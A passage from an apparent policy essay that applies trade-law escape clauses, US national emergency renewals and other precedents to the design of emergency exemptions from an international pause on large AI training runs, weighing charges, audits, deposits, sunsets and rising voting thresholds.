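Rosendorff and Milner wrote about trade, so applying their condition to AI training is an extrapolation. The main difficulty is that permission to train a very large model would be valuable at any time, because the pause would be holding everyone else back. Suppose the exemption in the example were worth 15 in a normal year instead of 2. No cost would then meet the condition, because deterring a false claim would take a cost above 15, and a government would rather leave and lose 12 than pay that much.

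Restricting the model to emergency use would make it less valuable in normal times. If a custodian kept the weights, allowed only questions about the epidemic and deleted the model afterwards, a company could not sell it and a defence ministry could not use it for anything else. The developers would still learn how to manage a large training run. The exemption might then be worth 3 in normal times and 17 in an emergency, and any cost between 3 and 12 would work.

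Confinement works better for a vaccine-design model than for a cyber-defence model, whose skill at finding flaws would be useful to many people long after the attack. It helps little when a government wants a model because it suspects a rival of secret training. Such a government wants the model's general power, which it would value even without a rival, so a price could not separate sincere requests from opportunistic ones.

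A state that receives an exemption could be required to give up other computation in return. This would follow the trade system's principle of reciprocity, under which a country that raises one barrier lowers another. Ten thousand H100s need about six days for a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so giving up an equal amount would leave that cluster idle for only six days. Giving up ten times as much would leave it idle for about two months.

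A fixed charge would burden small states more. Rosendorff and Milner studied only the case of two identical countries, but expected a country better able to absorb shocks to prefer a higher cost. A charge that the United States barely noticed could exclude a health ministry in a poorer country, so setting the charge as a share of a state's total computing power would be fairer.

Even a well-chosen price would not make the training safe. A government can lift a tariff and compensate the exporters it hurt, but it has no such remedy for a mistaken training run.

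### Checking the circumstances instead

In *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016), the political scientist Pelc asks how treaties can give governments the flexibility they need while preventing its abuse. In a 2009 article, Pelc had examined the option of checking whether a country's circumstances are really exceptional, instead of charging it for the flexibility. Such a check suits an AI pause because reviewers would have to examine the emergency anyway, and a poor country could pass as easily as a rich one.

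Checks work badly when they come late and a failed claim carries no penalty. The United States used the WTO escape clause to impose steel tariffs in March 2002, lost the resulting case in November 2003, and lifted the tariffs the next month. By then, American steelmakers had been protected for about 20 months, and the WTO's remedies did not apply retroactively. An AI developer needs only a few days to benefit from an emergency approval.

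Motives are also difficult to check. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) criticises legal tests that allow an exception only if a government acts for a single permitted purpose. It argues that trade policy comes from bargains in which industries seeking protection often ally with people who want to protect health or the environment. In a real epidemic, an AI company could similarly offer to build a vaccine model for a ministry partly because it wanted experience with larger training runs. Rejecting every request with mixed motives would exclude many of the developers most able to help, so it would be better to limit what a company could gain beyond the emergency.

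### Yearly renewal and American national emergencies

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 is a test case for whether a regular expiry date is enough to keep emergency powers from becoming permanent. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, a president must give public notice of an emergency, the declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can overturn it.

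The oldest emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter blocked Iranian government property in response to the hostage crisis in Iran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, according to Little (2025), who counted around 40 emergencies in force in January 2025.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* listed 44 emergencies in June 2026 that the president had renewed in the previous twelve months. The Preamble's count is 48. The Brennan Center's list omits later renewals and declarations, so the exact total in December 2026 is uncertain but probably in the high forties. In September, President Trump renewed the emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the 25th year in a row (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in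 a Row*).

Presidents have sometimes been careless about formally renewing or ending emergencies. One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 before the president renewed it. Nobody appears to have formally ended or renewed the 2009 emergency over H1N1 flu, or one that Trump declared in May 2020 over electricity grid security. He declared another emergency on the same subject in August 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

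Yearly renewal changes little because the president, who would lose the power, decides whether to renew it. Congress can end an emergency against the president's wishes only by overriding a veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. It could originally do so without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that method unusable. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The COVID-19 emergency ended in April 2023, when President Biden signed Congress's resolution.

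Many of these emergencies last for a less troubling reason. Most are the legal basis for sanctions, and the main sanctions law lets a president impose them only by declaring an emergency. A government may have good reasons to keep sanctions on North Korea for decades, but the law gives it no convenient ordinary way to do so. An AI pause would have the same problem if the emergency route were the only way to train a useful medical model, because officials would keep calling a long-term need an emergency.

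*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) proposes short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to a summary in EconoTimes (*Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers*, 2026). Approval by Congress would change the most, because an emergency would end if legislators did nothing.

### How other emergency measures ended

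| Case | How it began | What capped it | How and when it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's thirty-day power | Proposed in 2025 | 30 days, with no bar on repeats | Never in force |
| Ozone treaty's emergency allowance | Decision of the parties, 1997 | 20 tonnes | Still available |
| Pacific observer suspension | Chair's written proposal, 2020 | An end date, extended nine times | Members set a final date, 31 December 2022 |
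| Exceptions to the US virus pause | Agency decisions, 2014 | No limit on number or length | New rules replaced the pause in December 2017 |
| COVID-19 drug authorizations | Health Secretary's declaration, 2020 | Tests of evidence and alternatives, but no fixed end | Health Secretary set an end date of 29 June 2027 |
| Belgian permits for treated beet seed | Government decision, 2018 | 120 days each, repeatable | EU court ruled against such permits in January 2023 |
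| Urgent police use under the EU AI Act | EU law, applied from 2025 | 24 hours to request permission | Still available |
| US emergency over Iran | President's order, 1979 | One year, renewable | In force in summer 2026 |

A renewable time limit did not by itself end any of these measures. The Pacific suspension stopped after some members began to refuse extensions, and the Belgian permits stopped after a court intervened. In both cases, people who did not benefit from the measure ended it. The virus exceptions became unnecessary when officials finally completed the full review, so a deadline for the review may be as useful as a deadline for the exemption.

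### Sunsets and limits on repetition

If a training run takes only days, an expiry date on permission to train would do little to limit it, so an expiry date on use of the finished model would matter more. The custodian could destroy the encryption key on a fixed date unless members voted to keep the model, so the exemption would end if they did nothing. The Pacific commission did the opposite, counting members who did not reply as accepting each extension.

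The emergency clause could itself be set to expire every five years unless members readopt it. This would keep its limits from going unreviewed, as the ozone treaty's 20-tonne limit has. The clause might lapse shortly before it is needed, so members should vote on renewal well before it expires.

A limit on repeat use has some support in trade theory. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study governments that each know how much political pressure they face but cannot observe the pressure on others. WTO rules bar a country from using the escape clause on the same product again for as long as its last measure lasted. Bagwell and Staiger find that a limit of this kind can leave countries better off. A government that will lose the option for several years has a reason to save it for a serious emergency, even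 if other countries impose no penalty.

A bar on further exemptions that lasted only as long as the exempted training run would be almost meaningless for AI, since the applicant could apply again the following week. A two-year bar would be a stronger deterrent. It should apply to the state rather than the company, because the state could otherwise use another developer. A state could still face two real emergencies in two years, so the agreement could allow a second exemption if an outside body had declared a different danger.

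The Roman Republic went further, Ackerman recounts. In a crisis the Senate could ask the consuls, the two chief executives, to appoint a dictator for a single term of at most six months. A consul could not appoint himself, so the consuls had good reason to refuse unless the need was real. Rome named about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none broke the six-month rule. Ackerman thinks the system is unsuitable today because it would replace an experienced leader at the worst moment. That objection would not apply if negotiators made the thirty-day power in the MIRI draft non-renewable, because the Director-General would stay in office.

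### Publication, audits and deposits

Publishing each exemption with its reasons takes little effort, but it has not prevented repeat exemptions. American presidents announce every national emergency and European governments must report their emergency pesticide permits, yet both have been renewed repeatedly. Publication did let the European Food Safety Authority count the repeat permits and helped campaigners identify which ones to challenge in court, so it is most useful when someone has the power to act on what is published.

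Audits after the emergency could deter false claims. If auditors catch a false claim with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F*, they deter false claims worth less than *p* × *F* to the applicant. But a state can leave rather than accept the penalty, so *F* cannot usefully exceed what membership is worth to that state, which was 12 in the earlier example. Auditors who caught half of all false claims could therefore deter those worth less than 6. That would be enough for a confined model worth 3 in normal times, but far too little for an unrestricted one worth 15.

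A deposit would avoid some of this problem. The applicant could place money with a foreign bank before training began and get it back if the auditors accepted the claim. A state could not recover its deposit by leaving the agreement. An applicant would risk the whole sum by making a dishonest claim but would otherwise pay little in the end. Other members could lend the deposit to a government that could not afford it.

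Auditors would have to judge a claim by what the applicant knew at the time. An epidemic that fades after two months can look like a false alarm even if the ministry had good reason to fear it. If auditors kept the ministry's deposit, other governments might hesitate to apply in the next epidemic.

### Rising majorities

Ackerman's remedy is to require larger legislative majorities as an emergency continues. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then sustain the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60% of the vote, two more months 70%, and every later extension 80%.

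The rising threshold gives a steadily smaller minority the power to end the emergency. The president therefore has a reason to use the powers sparingly, to keep the opposition's support. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents, to stop the government from winning votes by hiding its mistakes.

If everyone voted, the thresholds would be 8, 9, 11 and 12 votes on the fifteen-member Council in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft. They would have no effect in the November draft, where the United States and China must already agree. They also would not have changed much in the Pacific, because no member objected to most of the extensions. Rising majorities work only if members have to vote and some of them want the measure to end.

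Ackerman's timetable also fits detention better than training. A person detained for six months suffers more than one detained for a week, so it makes sense to require more agreement as time passes. With training, much of the danger comes from the first run, when public alarm is greatest and a simple majority is easiest to find. A pause should therefore start with a high threshold and raise it for each further exemption. Ackerman has a similar rule for new emergencies. After one expires, the majority needed to declare another starts at the level the last one had reached, then falls every two months. For AI the decline should take years, so that a government whose exemption had just ended could not wait a few months and start again with a simple majority.
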